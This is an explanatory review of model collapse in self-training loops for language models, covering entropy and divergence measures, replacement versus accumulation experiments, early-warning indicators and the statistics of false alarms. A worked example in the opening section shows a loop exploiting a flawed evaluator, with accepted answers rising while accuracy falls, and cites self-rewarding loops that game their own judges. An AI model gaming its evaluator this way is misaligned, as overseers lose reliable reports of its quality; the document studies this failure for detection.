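# Early-warning signs of collapse in AI self-training: entropy, distributional drift and shared errors between generator and evaluator

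## How self-training loops work and how they fail

A self-training loop uses a model's outputs or judgments as training material or reward for the same model or its successor. Most of these models are language models, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers build self-training loops because good human text is running short and expert labelling is expensive. Each pass through the loop, called a generation, consists of producing data, selecting from it and training on the selection. Many loops improve a model for several generations, but some then damage it. Collapse is a lasting loss of diversity or correctness that the loop itself causes.

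### Three ways of closing the loop

In the plainest loop nobody selects anything. A developer trains a model on human text, samples a new corpus from it, trains the next model on that corpus and samples again. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at generation t as

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t

where D_0 is the distribution of human data, p_t the distribution of the current model's output and λ_t the synthetic share. At λ = 1 the human data drop out after the first pass. Lower values keep some of the original in play, and a developer can also add fresh data, meaning writing or measurements from outside the loop. This loop needs no intention behind it. A company that scrapes the web after earlier models have filled part of it with text is already running one, at an unknown λ.

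In a generate-filter-retrain loop, a model writes several answers to each problem, an evaluator scores or filters them, the developer discards the low-scoring answers and trains on the rest, and the new model attempts the problems again. The evaluator can be a second model acting as judge, a reward model fitted to human preferences, a majority vote among samples, or a program that runs unit tests. In STaR, an early example, the filter was mainly whether a worked solution reached the known answer. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, divide the cycle into data acquisition, data selection, optimisation and refinement of answers at the time of use, with automatic evaluation throughout. They use "self-improvement" only for cycles that run without continuing human correction and feed each round's output into the next.

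Reinforcement learning on the model's own judgments uses no stored corpus. The model answers a prompt several times, and a score computed from the model itself serves as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. The score may be the model's grade for its own answer, the answer's agreement with the majority of the samples, or the model's confidence. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. This is called label-free reinforcement learning when no reference answers are used at any stage. The loop can repeat thousands of times in one training run, and if the same parameters are used to generate and score answers, each update also changes the evaluator.

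Research on these loops has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July preprint, sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 340 concern training-time loops, and 74% of the whole collection appeared in 2026. Nearly all the systems in the collection keep a human auditing the outcome. Practice inside the leading companies is harder to establish because outsiders see only what the companies publish. *It's All Training* (2026), a September preprint from the French company PleIAs and university partners, describes frontier laboratories using state-of-the-art models to build internal datasets for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It lists MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA releases among those that rely on rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents. PleIAs's own corpus contains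 almost 80 billion tokens of generated text. Its main seeds are about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, though the arithmetic problems start from templates and the creative writing from randomly drawn instructions. The corpus is therefore a single generation anchored largely in human writing, and differs greatly from the product of a loop that has run ten times on its own output.

### Entropy, divergence and the usual scores

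Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x),

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Researchers apply the formula to two different objects: the distribution of the training data (data entropy) and the model's distribution over next tokens or answers (predictive entropy). Nothing in it refers to truth. A model certain of a wrong answer has the same entropy as a model certain of the right one.

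The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose human writers use a common construction 90% of the time and a rarer one 10%, so p = (0.9, 0.1), and a later model uses them at q = (0.99, 0.01). Then D(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives D(q‖p) = 0.071 nats. The order matters most when a case has disappeared. If q = (1, 0), then D(p‖q) is infinite while D(q‖p) is only 0.105, so an auditor who puts the current model first can miss the loss of a rare case almost entirely.

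Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt.

### Three failures under one name

Repeated sampling eliminates rare cases even if every model copies its training data perfectly. An outcome with probability q fails to appear in M independent draws with probability (1 − q)^M, and once it is absent, only data from outside that sample can bring it back. For example, if one common sentence pattern has probability 0.9 and 100 rare ones have probability 0.001 each, a generation of 1,000 sentences will miss about 37 of the rare patterns, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. Entropy falls only from 0.79 to about 0.73 nats, and the common pattern stays about as frequent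 as before. In theory, then, the number of surviving rare cases drops first, entropy falls more slowly, and an average test score dominated by common cases changes last.

A self-training loop can fail through optimisation against a flawed evaluator even without sampling noise, provided some wrong answers pass more easily than right ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are wrong in a way the evaluator can detect, and 2% are wrong in a way it cannot. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the detectable errors and all of the undetectable ones, and each new model produces answers in the same proportions as those accepted. The proportions then change as follows.

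| Generation | Right answers | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 59.8% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 85.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 78.5% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 30 | 56.0% | 94.4% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks at the third generation and ends below its starting point, while the acceptance rate, the only figure available without correct answers, keeps climbing. The false-acceptance rate, in the last column, jumps in the first generation, well before accuracy falls, but such a jump does not reliably predict a decline. If the evaluator had accepted undetectable errors at 90%, the same rate as correct answers, the false-acceptance rate would still have risen sharply, because filtering removes the detectable errors, but accuracy would have levelled off at about 97%. The rates here are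 invented, but Chen and colleagues list self-rewarding loops that exploit their own judges among the field's recurrent failures. They also observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where formal verifiers do the checking and weakest where a model assesses itself.

Sharpening moves probability onto the answer that a model already favours. This happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples, or when it trains on text sampled at low temperature, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, an entropy of 1.09 nats. Suppose also that the favourite is right on 60% of questions and one of the alternatives is right on the rest. Pass@1 starts at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36. If training pushes all the probability onto the favourite, pass@1 rises to 0.60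 and entropy falls to zero, but the model can then never produce the right answer on the other 40% of questions, however many times it is sampled.

Predictive entropy is the first signal to change here. It falls from the earliest updates, and on any one question it falls in the same way whether the model's most likely answer is right or wrong. Similar narrowing can also appear before any output is fed back into training. *It's All Training* reports that one large model, prompted with rotating instructions, settled into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. It describes training a separate query-writing model instead, with instructions drawn at random along six axes, such as user profile and complexity.

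### The experiment behind the term

The term "model collapse" comes from a 2023 preprint and the *Nature* article that followed it in July 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the article, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define it as a degenerative process in which data produced by generative models pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the improbable events lie. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variance. They identify finite sampling as the primary cause, and limits on what a model can express and flaws in the learning procedure as secondary causes.

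For their small language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on the wikitext2 dataset, which lowered its perplexity on held-out real text from 115 to 34. They then split the training set into 64-token blocks, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations, a corpus the same size as the original. They ran the chain for nine generations with each of five random seeds.

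Performance on real text got worse when no original data was kept and each generation trained for five passes over the data. The size of the drop is unclear. The article describes losing performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but these can't be scores before and after, because the starting model scores 34. If they are the range of the increase, later generations would score between 54 and 62, while the axis of the accompanying plot runs from 35 to 60. Performance degraded only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was kept at each generation, but that setting also used ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained data.

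Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigns high probability, but also a growing tail of sequences that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The experiment used five-way beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so sharpening presumably caused some of the damage that the article's theory attributes to finite sampling. However, every prompt came from real text, which tied each generation to the human data more closely than a free-running loop would.

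The theory covers much simpler cases. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation re-estimates a discrete distribution from a finite sample, one outcome must eventually have all the probability, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its initial probability. If each generation instead fits a normal distribution to samples from the previous one, the variance goes to zero with probability one, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

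### Replace or accumulate

Both proofs assume that each generation's data replace the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that people don't delete the internet's existing data after training a model. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each new synthetic corpus is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a 9-million-parameter model, the test loss (the logarithm of perplexity) started at 1.82. Under replacement it rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, a rise in perplexity from about 6 to about 18. Under accumulation it was 1.74 by the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. The largest model, with 126 million parameters, went from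 1.71 to 2.23 under replacement and to 1.59 under accumulation. The paper's table gives these losses as single values without error bars.

Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so a control experiment used an all-synthetic corpus that grew at the same pace. Loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation. When the sampling temperature was 0.3 instead of 1.0, replacement raised the loss to 5.82 by the fourth generation and 9.85 by the tenth, while accumulation kept it at 1.75.

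Linear regression shows why error keeps growing under replacement but stays bounded under accumulation. Each generation fits a line to labels that the previous fit produced, plus new noise. One unit of error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of input dimensions and T the number of data points added per generation. Under replacement, each generation's noise adds one unit, so the expected squared error after n generations is n units. Under accumulation, generation i's data make up only 1/i of the dataset, so their noise adds 1/i² units, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the expected squared error is 10 units under replacement, 1.55 under accumulation and 2.93 with the growing all-synthetic corpus.

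A model can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the accumulating loop on variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces, and test error rose slowly. Samples still varied along major lines such as gender, but glasses and accessories stopped appearing, even though the models could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph that contained them.

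Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern test loss on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without bound. Four concern the shape of the distribution: variance shrinking to zero, modes merging or disappearing, tails disappearing, or data appearing that the real distribution would never contain. The last is a change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of data and performance. In a 2023 study of face images by Alemohammad and colleagues, which kept the real data and added synthetic data, the error measure doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse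 avoided because error had stopped rising.

The position paper shares two authors with the accumulation paper and also sides with accumulation. In it, Schaeffer and colleagues judge catastrophic or unbounded growth in loss unlikely as long as real data stay in the mix and datasets keep growing. They argue in part that complete collapse would take a very long time. In the discrete model above, the expected number of generations until a single outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the starting entropy, which for web-scale text would mean trillions of models. That calculation covers only the endpoint, and outcomes rare enough to turn up about once per sample begin to vanish in the first generation, whatever the sample size. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect real tails and modes to disappear, at a rate they call unclear.

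Later replies have narrowed the claim for accumulation without overturning it. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulation keeps models close to the truth even as the human share of the data tends to zero. The proof requires smoothness conditions and requires every model to give some probability to every possible output. They think neural networks mostly satisfy these assumptions, at least approximately. They also construct families of distributions for which the first model, trained on real data, is excellent but the second can already be far off, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

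*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against using averages at all, because a developer trains one chain of models and cannot average over many. For example, the variance of the refitted bell curve stays constant when averaged over all possible runs, because each estimate is unbiased, but it shrinks toward zero in almost every individual run.

A more pessimistic line of theory, which its proponents call strong model collapse, holds that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts that share at as little as 0.1%. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the underlying analysis does not involve a loop, since the synthetic labels come from one fixed, faulty predictor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a September preprint, starts from the resulting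 lower limit on error but also derives conditions under which synthetic data help by reducing bias.

Two other papers from 2026 examine how outside data enter the loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* treats many models that learn from one another as a network. A model collapses if some path leads to it from a model cut off from stable sources, but a model trained only on synthetic text can be safe if its supplier is stable. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at ICML 2026, proves for normal distributions that adding real data at a constant rate works better than adding the same total at a declining rate, and that any declining schedule fails in the long run. This probably doesn't contradict the accumulation results, where the human share also declines, because accumulation keeps the early synthetic data too, and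 those are close to the original.

The largest experiment bearing on the dispute covers only one generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and text from a 7-billion-parameter generator. Rephrased web pages did no visible harm, and a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as pure web text 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Models trained only on textbook-style documents that the generator wrote from scratch had clearly higher loss than models trained on web text. Mixtures with two-thirds textbook-style text also did worse than web text, but mixtures with one-third did better after about 20 billion tokens.

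## What makes a measurement an early warning

Many quantities change while a self-training loop damages a model, but few would make a useful alarm. A leading indicator has to meet four requirements. It must change before the failure it is meant to predict, and it must not trigger the alarm in runs that remain healthy. Its lead time, the number of generations or training steps between alarm and failure, must be long enough for the developer to act. The developer must also have fixed the alarm threshold before seeing how the run ended.

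The flawed evaluator from the previous section illustrates all four. Suppose the developer tracks its false-acceptance rate and sounds an alarm once the rate passes 50%, which happens in generation 2. Accuracy starts to fall in generation 4, drops back below 90% in generation 12 and falls below its starting value of 60% in generation 29. The alarm's lead time is therefore 2, 10 or 27 generations, depending on which event counts as failure. Whether that is enough depends on how long the response takes. If collecting new human data takes three generations, a two-generation warning comes too late.

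The alarm also goes off in generation 2 of the harmless version, where the evaluator accepts undetectable errors no more often than right answers. Raising the threshold to 95% would prevent this, because the false-acceptance rate reaches 98.3% in the failing run and never exceeds 90% in the harmless one. But that threshold is chosen with knowledge of both runs, and it gives a false alarm with a more lenient evaluator. An evaluator that accepts 97% of right answers and 97% of undetectable errors also does no harm, yet its false-acceptance rate passes 95% in generation 3, just as in the failing run.

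Setting a threshold in advance is difficult when nobody knows what values are normal. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, which evaluated warning methods for ecosystem managers, found no predefined reference levels for its indicators, so it raised an alert when an indicator left the range containing 95% of its past values. A developer can adopt such a rule before training starts, but a healthy series will leave the range about once in 20 measurements. If the measurements are independent, a healthy run of 20 generations has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20).

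Waiting for a second alarm reduces false alarms but shortens the lead time. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* tested this by predicting recoveries in simulated cod populations. When an alarm required signals in two or more consecutive years, false alarms occurred in 7% of the simulations without a recovery. The method still detected up to 83% of the recoveries, though later than with single signals.

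### Coincident signs, lagging signs and causes

A coincident sign changes at the same time as the failure, and a lagging sign changes after it. The same measurement can change category depending on how we define failure. The disappearance of rare sentence patterns can be a leading sign if failure means a worse average test score. But if failure means losing those patterns, their disappearance is the failure itself, and the average score is a lagging sign.

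A cause of collapse is not always an early warning of it. The share of synthetic data in the training mixture helps determine whether a model collapses, but the developer knows it from the start and it may stay constant throughout the run. It can therefore help estimate the risk of collapse, but not when collapse will come. An indicator also need not be a cause, and correcting the indicator need not correct the problem. For example, a higher sampling temperature spreads out a model's answers and so raises their entropy, but it does not restore anything the model has forgotten.

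A beehive's temperature can be an indicator of the colony's decline without being its cause. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, so a falling temperature may reflect a weakening colony. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperature records from ten hives. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers tested rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the similarity of successive measurements) as warning signs. These are the standard signs of critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

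Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. Proverbio and colleagues measured how well each indicator separated the two groups using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A simple fall in mean temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66.

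They chose the alarm threshold for mean temperature after the fact, to best balance missed collapses against false alarms. Even so, the alarm went off in all ten hives on 20-minute readings. On daily averages, it went off in all five surviving hives but only three of the five that collapsed. They could not calculate lead times because nobody had recorded exactly when the colonies died out. With ten hives, these figures are rough, but they show that a sign can behave as theory predicts and still be useless as an alarm.

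### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity is the share of failures that a detector catches. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, meaning how often failure begins at all, then Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is right:

P(collapse | alarm) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

Suppose collapse begins in 5% of generations, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 generations, 50 begin a collapse, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises about 47.5 false alarms among the 950 healthy generations, so only about 46% of its alarms are correct. That share drops to 14% if collapse begins in 1% of generations and rises to 80% if it begins in 20%. With collapse beginning in 5% of generations and sensitivity still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.5% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct.

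An alarm that is right 46% of the time can still be useful, since it raises the estimated probability of collapse from 5% to 46%. That could justify further tests even if it does not justify stopping the run. When this detector raises no alarm, the probability that a collapse is beginning falls to 1.1%.

A detector can achieve a low false-alarm rate by rarely raising an alarm. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) tested a detector on traders whose positions other people copy automatically, using a plan registered in advance. The detector raised false alarms on 16 of 404 stable traders (4.0%), compared with 7.4% to 22.5% for simpler methods. But it caught only 2.1% of the traders who later blew up, so alarms were less common among those traders than among stable ones. The median lead time of about 49 days covers only the few blow-ups the detector caught.

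Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. They used data from a simulated population under growing environmental stress, a laboratory population of water fleas heading for a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past climate shift. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then simulated 500 series from each model and tested how well a trend in variance told them apart. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the variance trend detected 25% of the crashes for the simulated population, 5.0% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core. The last two rates are no better than raising alarms at random. Detecting 90% of the crashes would have caused false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable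 series, respectively.

A second method, which compared how well the two models fitted each series, did much better. It caught 61%, 34% and 100% of the crashes at the same 5% false-alarm rate. But it had an advantage, because the test series came from the same two models it compared. There is no equally simple and accepted model of how self-training loops approach collapse.

### What a handful of runs can show

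Collapse experiments usually repeat each setting only a few times, which leaves a detector's sensitivity uncertain even if it catches every collapse. For example, Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, found that a fall in predictive entropy preceded visible collapse in five of five runs, with a median lead of two generations. A detector with true sensitivity p catches five out of five with probability p^5, which is 5% when p is 0.55, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 55%. Showing sensitivity above 80% at the same confidence level would take 14 detections in 14 runs.

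Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more data. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per run raises no alarm in n healthy runs with probability 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a researcher therefore needs 59 healthy runs without an alarm, or 93 if one alarm occurs. At ten generations per run, 59 runs require training 590 models.

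If a detector raises no alarms in five healthy runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. If it also flags all of five collapsing runs, its sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. If both rates are at these bounds and 5% of runs collapse, only 6% of its alarms will be correct.

These calculations assume independent runs. Successive generations of one run are not independent, and five random seeds of the same small model on the same data test only one setting. They also assume that the researcher chose the indicator in advance. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to move before or after the failure in each run. It will move first in all five runs with probability 1/32. A researcher who tries 20 independent measurements of this kind has a 47% chance of finding at least one that moves first in all five runs.

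### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Searching a collapsed system's history for whatever moved first, a common way to look for warning signs, can mislead. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a stable system that could collapse only by chance, and selected the runs that collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, even though the system had not become less stable.

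The selection caused the rise. A system that collapses by chance usually moves from its normal state to the point of no return quickly, through a series of steps mostly in the same direction. During those steps, the values spread out and each one resembles the last, so variance and autocorrelation both rise. The ecologist J. M. Drake replied that the pattern might then be used to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, responded by running the same analysis on a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. When they selected runs with an unusually large fluctuation, they found the same rises.

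The fallacy is named after a mistake prosecutors can make, which is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. With early warnings, the mistake is to confuse the probability of a signal before a collapse with the probability of a collapse after a signal. In the base-rate example, the first is 80% and the second is 46%. A study that includes only collapsed systems can estimate the first but has no data on the second.

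*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it examined, but also in seven other episodes that did not end in a crash. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, therefore considers it essential to also monitor systems that do not collapse.

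Self-training experiments can include such systems more easily than ecology can, because researchers can run the loop again. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' comparison could serve as a design, with the replacement runs as failures and the accumulation runs as healthy controls. But an indicator that separates those two groups might only be detecting which data each group received, which the developer already knows. Comparing runs that have the same settings, only some of which collapse, would be a harder and more useful test.

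### A benchmark with a fixed false-alarm rate

Mullett (2026), in the preprint *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, applied several of these principles to systems that use their own output as input. The preprint proposes three warning signs. Gain measures whether the system amplifies disturbances, persistence measures how strongly its recent internal state shapes what comes next, and diversity measures the range of its behaviour. Before a collapse, gain should rise, diversity should fall, and persistence should hold steady or rise.

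Mullett accepted a detector only if it raised alarms on 3% to 7% of the healthy cases, a band he fixed before testing any of the standard detectors. He used the band so that a detector could not look good simply by raising more alarms than the others. He founded a company that has filed a provisional patent application on related monitoring methods, although the results did not favour his own detector.

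The market data are minute-by-minute records for six US-listed funds and notes, cut into two-hour segments. The 16 failing segments come from only two episodes, the collapse of products that bet against market volatility in February 2018 and the trading halts of March 2020. With only 38 healthy segments as controls, one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points, and only a detector with exactly two false alarms can fall inside the band.

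The recommender data are much larger. Mullett replayed each user's film ratings from the public MovieLens-25M collection through a fixed recommendation program for 50 steps. A case counted as a failure if the program did not recover films the user was known to have liked. This produced 35,584 failures and 4,755 controls. Because 88% of the cases were failures, about 88% of a random detector's alarms would be correct, so the share of correct alarms is a poor measure of a detector here. The replay also differs from a live service, where recommendations influence what people watch next.

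Mullett tested six standard families of detectors and his own, which required extreme values of all three signs in three consecutive windows. None was accepted on either data set. The table shows his detector at its pre-registered setting and the most informative of the others.

| Data | Detector | Alarms on controls | Alarms on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Autocorrelation | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) |
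| Markets | Permutation entropy (irregularity in the order of values) | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| Markets | Mullett's own | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Recommender | Matrix profile (unusual stretches of a series) | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| Recommender | Mullett's own | 0 of 4,755 | 0 of 35,584 |

In the market rows, both standard detectors raised alarms more often on healthy segments than on failing ones. The matrix profile result is more ambiguous. Its false-alarm rate was below the required band and it missed 89% of failures, but it was about eight times as likely to raise an alarm on a failure as on a control. In an exploratory analysis, Mullett loosened his own detector's threshold to the median of the control data, and it caught 7.5% of recommender failures with false alarms on 0.2% of controls. His results rule out these detectors at the required false-alarm rate but do not show that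 the signals are uninformative.

The market data also show why the band had to be set in advance. When Mullett split the records into one-hour segments, one autocorrelation detector had a false-alarm rate of 8.0%. The detector failed under the original band but would have passed if he had raised the upper limit to 8% afterwards.

At 50 steps, the three signs differed between failing and healthy users in the predicted direction, but only slightly. The largest difference, in diversity, was 0.17 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm based on that sign alone and set to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 7% of failures. The pattern also failed to hold at 40 steps, where the difference in gain was reversed, and at 60 steps, where the differences in persistence and diversity were no longer distinguishable from zero.

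Mullett used language-model training only as a secondary check. He read the perplexity values off the published plots of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment and found that all three signs moved as predicted. But he calculated all three from perplexity, the same quantity used to measure the damage, so they could hardly give advance notice of it. The diversity sign measured how much the five runs differed from one another, not how varied any one model's output was. The only healthy reference was generation 0, before the loop had started, and Mullett did not test any detector's false-alarm rate on these data.

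## Entropy of the training data and of the model's predictions

Entropy may give early warning of collapse, because a model's loss of variety should appear in the spread of its data or predictions. However, researchers use the word for at least four quantities, and in some models one of them rises while another falls.

### Four kinds of entropy

Data entropy measures the variety of the text or images that a generation of models trains on. For text, a researcher can count how often each word, phrase or sentence pattern occurs and calculate entropy from the shares. The result depends on what the researcher counts, since a corpus can keep its range of words while losing its range of plots.

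Next-token entropy, the usual form of predictive entropy, can be computed exactly and without counting, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. Researchers then average the entropy over positions. If they measure each generation on its own output, the text changes along with the model. Using a probe set, the same inputs for every generation, avoids this.

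To calculate entropy over final answers, a researcher samples several responses to a question, extracts the answer from each and counts how often each one occurs. The calculation leaves out how the model reached its answers. Semantic entropy, or entropy over meanings, extends this method to free text by grouping responses that mean the same thing. Two responses belong in the same group if each implies the other, usually as judged by another model, so "He died in 1821" and "1821 was the year of his death" are counted together.

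Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. In the preprint *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. They sampled 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but both entropies fell in three other models.

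For example, suppose a model gives four different answers equally often and always derives each one the same way. Its answers and its full responses then both have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. After training, it always gives the same answer but picks one of eight derivations uniformly at random. Answer entropy has fallen to zero, while the entropy of the full responses has risen to ln 8 = 2.08 nats. An alarm triggered by a drop in full-response entropy would miss this loss of answer diversity.

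Averaging over tokens can also make a change in entropy look smaller. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain and left the rest nearly unchanged. If most tokens are close to certain, the average barely reflects the entropy at the few points where a response can branch.

### Why small samples understate entropy

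Researchers who count answers, meanings or phrases usually put the observed shares into the entropy formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average. For example, two tosses of a fair coin land on the same side half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and on different sides half the time, which gives 0.693 nats. The average estimate is 0.347 nats, half the true value.

The reason is general. If p is the true distribution and p̂ the observed shares in a sample of n, then

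H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(x) ln p(x) − D(p̂‖p)

The first term equals the true entropy on average, because the observed shares equal the true probabilities on average. The divergence is never negative, so subtracting it lowers the estimate. When the sample is large, D(p̂‖p) is close to ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p, and (p̂ − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n. Summing over K categories gives an average shortfall of about

(K − 1)/2n nats

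*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the same expression for language data. With 50 categories, the estimate is too low by about 0.02 nats for 1,000 samples and 0.25 nats for 100. A developer who cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 between generations would see the estimated entropy drop by roughly 0.2 nats even if the model had not changed.

Keeping the sample size constant removes that false alarm but can hide a real decline. Suppose a model's answers are spread evenly over 200 meanings and, some generations later, over only 50. The true entropy falls by 1.39 nats, from 5.30 to 3.91. With 50 samples each time, the average plug-in estimate falls only from 3.75 to 3.35, because 50 samples can include at most 50 of the original 200 meanings.

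The oldest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/2n to the estimate, where K is the number of categories and n is the number of samples. When K is unknown, researchers substitute the number of categories they observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes, but that number is too low in the cases where the correction matters most. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the plug-in estimate is reliable in the worst case only when samples far outnumber categories. Paninski (2003) warned that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of such estimates, and that "corrected" estimates can remain biased.

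*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the Miller–Madow correction to mutual information, which is calculated from entropies and cannot be negative. The correction averaged 0.11 bits where data were plentiful, but it failed badly where they were sparse, averaging 3.7 bits and pushing the estimates below zero. These impossible values made the error obvious, but several other corrections failed without producing any.

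Semantic entropy is especially exposed, because studies typically sample about ten responses per question. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It starts from the singletons, the meanings that appear only once. If ten responses fall into five meanings with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, there are three singletons, and the estimated coverage C is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. In other words, about 30% of further responses would probably carry a meaning not yet seen. The number of meanings is then estimated at 5/0.7, or about seven. The corrected entropy is

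H = −Σ C p̂ ln(C p̂) / [1 − (1 − C p̂)^n]

where the denominator gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed. The plug-in estimate for these ten responses is 1.36 nats, Miller–Madow gives 1.56 and the coverage correction 1.81.

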